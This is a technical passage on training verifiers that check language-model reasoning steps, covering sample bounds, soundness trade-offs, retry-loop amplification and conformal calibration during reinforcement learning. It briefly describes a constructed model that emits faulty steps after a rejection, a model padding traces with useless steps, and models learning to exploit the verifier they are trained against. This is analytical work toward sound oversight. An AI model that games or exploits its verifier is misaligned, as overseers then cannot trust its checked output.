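Training requires a "gold standard" source that supplies every correct solution to each training problem, which is realistic only if each problem has few. The learner arranges a problem's solutions as a tree that branches wherever two solutions differ. At each point in the tree, it marks as wrong every possible next step that is not in the tree. Any faulty trace must leave the tree at some step, so a verifier that rejects all these wrong steps rejects every faulty trace for that problem. The set of possible steps must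 be finite so that the learner can list the wrong ones.

The proof for simple verifiers then works with problems in place of traces, and the bound is again 337 examples. Each example is now a problem with its complete set of solutions instead of a single labelled trace.

"Correct" here means "matches a reference solution". If the only reference solution to the fraction problem begins "Let the numerator be $x$", the verifier must reject a solution that begins "Let the numerator be $n$". A step in ordinary prose can be worded in so many ways that a complete list of solutions is rarely possible.

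A program can also use a verifier this strong to solve problems. If there is one reference solution and 1,000 possible steps at each position, the program can try each step until the verifier accepts one, then move on to the next position. It finds a ten-step solution in at most 10,000 queries, although there are $1000^{10}$ possible traces. Learning such a verifier can therefore be as hard as learning to solve the problems.

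### Accepting most correct solutions

When a problem has many correct solutions, the source may supply only one, chosen at random. In this setting, Balcan and colleagues require the verifier to reject every faulty trace and, on most problems, to accept at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the correct traces.

The learner keeps every candidate that accepts all the training solutions. It accepts a new trace only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is always among them, so a faulty trace never passes on any problem. The cost is that one overly strict candidate can block a correct trace until a training example eliminates it. The proof gives a sufficient sample size of

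$$m=\frac{|H|\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta\varepsilon},$$

which grows with $|H|$ itself instead of its logarithm. The table compares the three goals for a million candidates, with $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\eta$ all equal to 0.05:

| Goal | Training data | Enough examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Traces labelled with the first faulty step | 337 traces |
| Trustable, few correct solutions | Problems with all their correct solutions | 337 problems |
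| Trustable, many correct solutions | Problems with one random correct solution each | 277 million problems |

No algorithm can avoid this growth for every family. For example, the possible traces for a single problem might fall into a million groups, exactly one of which is faulty. Each candidate verifier rejects one group and accepts all the others. A correct training trace shows only that its own group is fine, so it eliminates only the candidate that rejects that group. After 250,000 traces, at least 750,000 groups are still unseen. To accept half of the correct traces, the verifier has to accept many unseen groups, and there is at least a one-in-three chance that the faulty group is among them.

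Some families of candidate verifiers avoid the problem. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference and each candidate allows a different subset of them, which makes about a million candidates. The learner can accept a trace if every rule the trace uses has appeared in the training solutions. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules rather than the number of candidates.

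All these results assume that $H$ contains a perfect verifier. Without one, the vote of the remaining candidates could accept a faulty trace, and there might be no candidate that fits all the training data. The results for simple verifiers also assume that the labels match the perfect verifier's verdicts, but annotators often disagree about where the first error is.

### Two kinds of mistake

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that keeps learning while a reasoner responds to it. In each round, the verifier receives a trace, predicts the first faulty step and then learns the correct prediction from an expert. The traces can come in any order from any source, so the reasoner may adapt to earlier verdicts. The theory counts mistakes over the whole sequence instead of estimating an error rate.

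The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a faulty step, by flagging the fault too late or not at all. It makes a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct step by flagging it too early. Soundness mistakes are usually worse because later steps build on the accepted error, while after a wrong rejection the reasoner may only need to try again.

If accepting a wrong step and rejecting a correct one count equally as mistakes, the verifier can follow a majority vote of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those candidates, so a verifier that starts with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects, and each mistake may then eliminate only one candidate.

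Allowing a few soundness mistakes makes a large difference. A formula in *Verify to Amplify* gives these upper limits for any family of a million candidates:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Total mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

The trade-off can be even sharper for a family in which each candidate rejects exactly one trace out of a million. A verifier that must be perfectly sound may wrongly reject 999,999 correct traces before it identifies the faulty one. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept every trace until it has accepted the faulty one, and then it makes no more mistakes.

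For other families, perfect soundness requires no extra mistakes. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, a verifier can start by accepting only the moves listed in the problem and add each move it wrongly rejects. It never accepts an illegal move, and it makes no more mistakes than there are moves to learn.

### Building a strong reasoner from a weak one

The retry loop that gets wrong steps past a simple verifier can be useful if the verifier was trained on that loop. Suppose a model has at least a 30% chance of writing a correct next step whenever all its earlier steps are correct. Its chance of completing a ten-step trace correctly could be as low as $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. With a perfect verifier and up to 18 independent tries per step, that chance would be at least 98%.

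*Verify to Amplify* extends this to a learned verifier. The training procedure is:

1. Run the retry loop on random training problems, using the current verifier.
2. Ask the expert to check the verifier's decisions, and update the verifier when it has made a mistake.
3. Test all the versions of the verifier from this process on fresh problems, and keep one that rarely makes either kind of mistake.

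The finished system returns a trace or answers "I don't know" if it runs out of tries. Let $M_s$ and $M_c$ be the most soundness and completeness mistakes that the learning algorithm can make, and let $\varepsilon$ be a total error rate that the user sets. With high probability over training, the system returns a faulty trace on at most a fraction

$$\varepsilon_s=\varepsilon\,\frac{M_s}{M_s+M_c}$$

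of new problems. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $M_s=1$ and $M_c=19$, that is 0.25%. A perfectly sound algorithm has $M_s=0$ and never returns a faulty trace. The theorem also limits how often the system answers "I don't know", which CROP's guarantee does not do for abstentions. This limit depends on how many problems the model has a reasonable chance on at every step. Several models can share the work, as long as at least one of them is good enough at each step.

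Labeling the steps takes a lot of expert work. In this example, the proof requires about 3,200 problems in the first training stage, and the expert may have to check up to 180 attempted steps on each. If every problem has only a few correct solutions, a program can replace the expert by checking whether an attempted step continues one of them. The "correct" label must also mean that the step makes progress, because otherwise a model could write true but useless steps until it ran out of room.

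Recordings of a perfect verifier at work cannot always replace this interactive training. The paper constructs a model that behaves normally until a verifier rejects one of its correct steps, and then often proposes a particular faulty step. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so the recordings almost never contain that step. A verifier trained on $m$ recordings must either reject correct steps at a substantial rate or accept faulty ones at a rate of order $d/m$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Interactive training reduces the rate of soundness errors to about $1/m$.

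These theorems still assume that the family contains a perfect verifier and that the expert makes no mistakes. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy human feedback as an open question and acknowledge that their algorithms may be too slow in practice.

### Using conformal scores in training

Reinforcement learning extends the search by changing the model itself so that it produces high-reward outputs more often. If a verifier supplies the reward, each update makes the model more likely to produce steps that the verifier accepts.

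Several methods from 2026 use conformal thresholds inside training, but the thresholds often have little to do with whether steps are sound. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, use them to limit how much each update can change the model. Their score for a response is

$$W=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/L},$$

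where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and the model at the start of the training round give to response $y$ on problem $x$, and $L$ is the length of the response. Standard methods "clip" this ratio at fixed limits, which reduces the incentive to push it further. Yang and colleagues set the limits from recent scores so that about a fraction $\alpha$ of new scores should fall outside them.

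The model changes between rounds, so old and new scores are not exchangeable. The theorem accounts for this with two extra terms:

$$\Pr(\text{score outside the limits})\le\alpha+2\epsilon_t+2D_t.$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ measures how much the stored scores differ from the distributions they came from, and $D_t$ measures how far the distribution has drifted since. With $\alpha=5\%$, $\epsilon_t=2\%$ and $D_t=3\%$, the bound is 15%. The theorem does not determine how large the two terms will be. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B models, the method outperformed fixed limits on difficult mathematics problems, but Yang and colleagues note that $\alpha$ does not guarantee any improvement in reward.

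*Code Consistency Preference Optimization Verification for Language Model Alignment* (2026) comes closer to judging steps. It scores each step by how often repeated execution gives the expected output, then calibrates a threshold on the lowest step score in each trace. This calibration ensures only that most new traces have no step below the threshold, although the paper presents it as a guarantee that all retained steps are consistent. If most calibration traces contain a step that works only 20% of the time, the threshold will be low enough to let such steps through.

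### Does any guarantee survive training?

A threshold calibrated before a model update has no guarantee afterwards, because the updated model writes different traces. Research on other systems that learn by trial and error reaches the same conclusion. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) requires freezing the system after any update and recalibrating it on new data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on control systems, carries a threshold over to the next version by adding a margin for the change in behaviour. That margin requires a known limit on how much the update can change the scores, which would be hard to establish for a language model's reasoning.

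Recalibrating during training can keep coverage close to its target at the points where recalibration happens. *C-GRPO* (2026) recalibrates at regular checkpoints and reports that coverage on six benchmarks was never more than 0.2 percentage points below the target at the time, a shortfall small enough to be chance. The guarantee applies at the checkpoints but not to the updates between them.

A team that has finished training can freeze the model, label fresh traces and run CROP as usual. The bound then holds for the final model, however it was trained, but the verifier may have become less useful. Suppose 20% of the original model's traces contained an error and the verifier gave nearly all of those errors high risk scores. CROP could keep most of the correct steps. Now suppose training halves the share of traces with errors to 10%, but the verifier scores the remaining errors as safe.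 Even the strictest cut-off would let an error through in about 10% of traces, so CROP could not meet a 5% target and would keep no steps.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes the same weakness in conformal failure detectors, which work for a frozen system but become less reliable when the system is trained against them. It recommends also scoring the trained system with a panel of verifiers that were not used in training. For reasoning traces, a team could train against one verifier and use another in CROP. The second verifier would still need new calibration labels and might share some of the first one's errors. However, the model would not have learned to exploit it directly.
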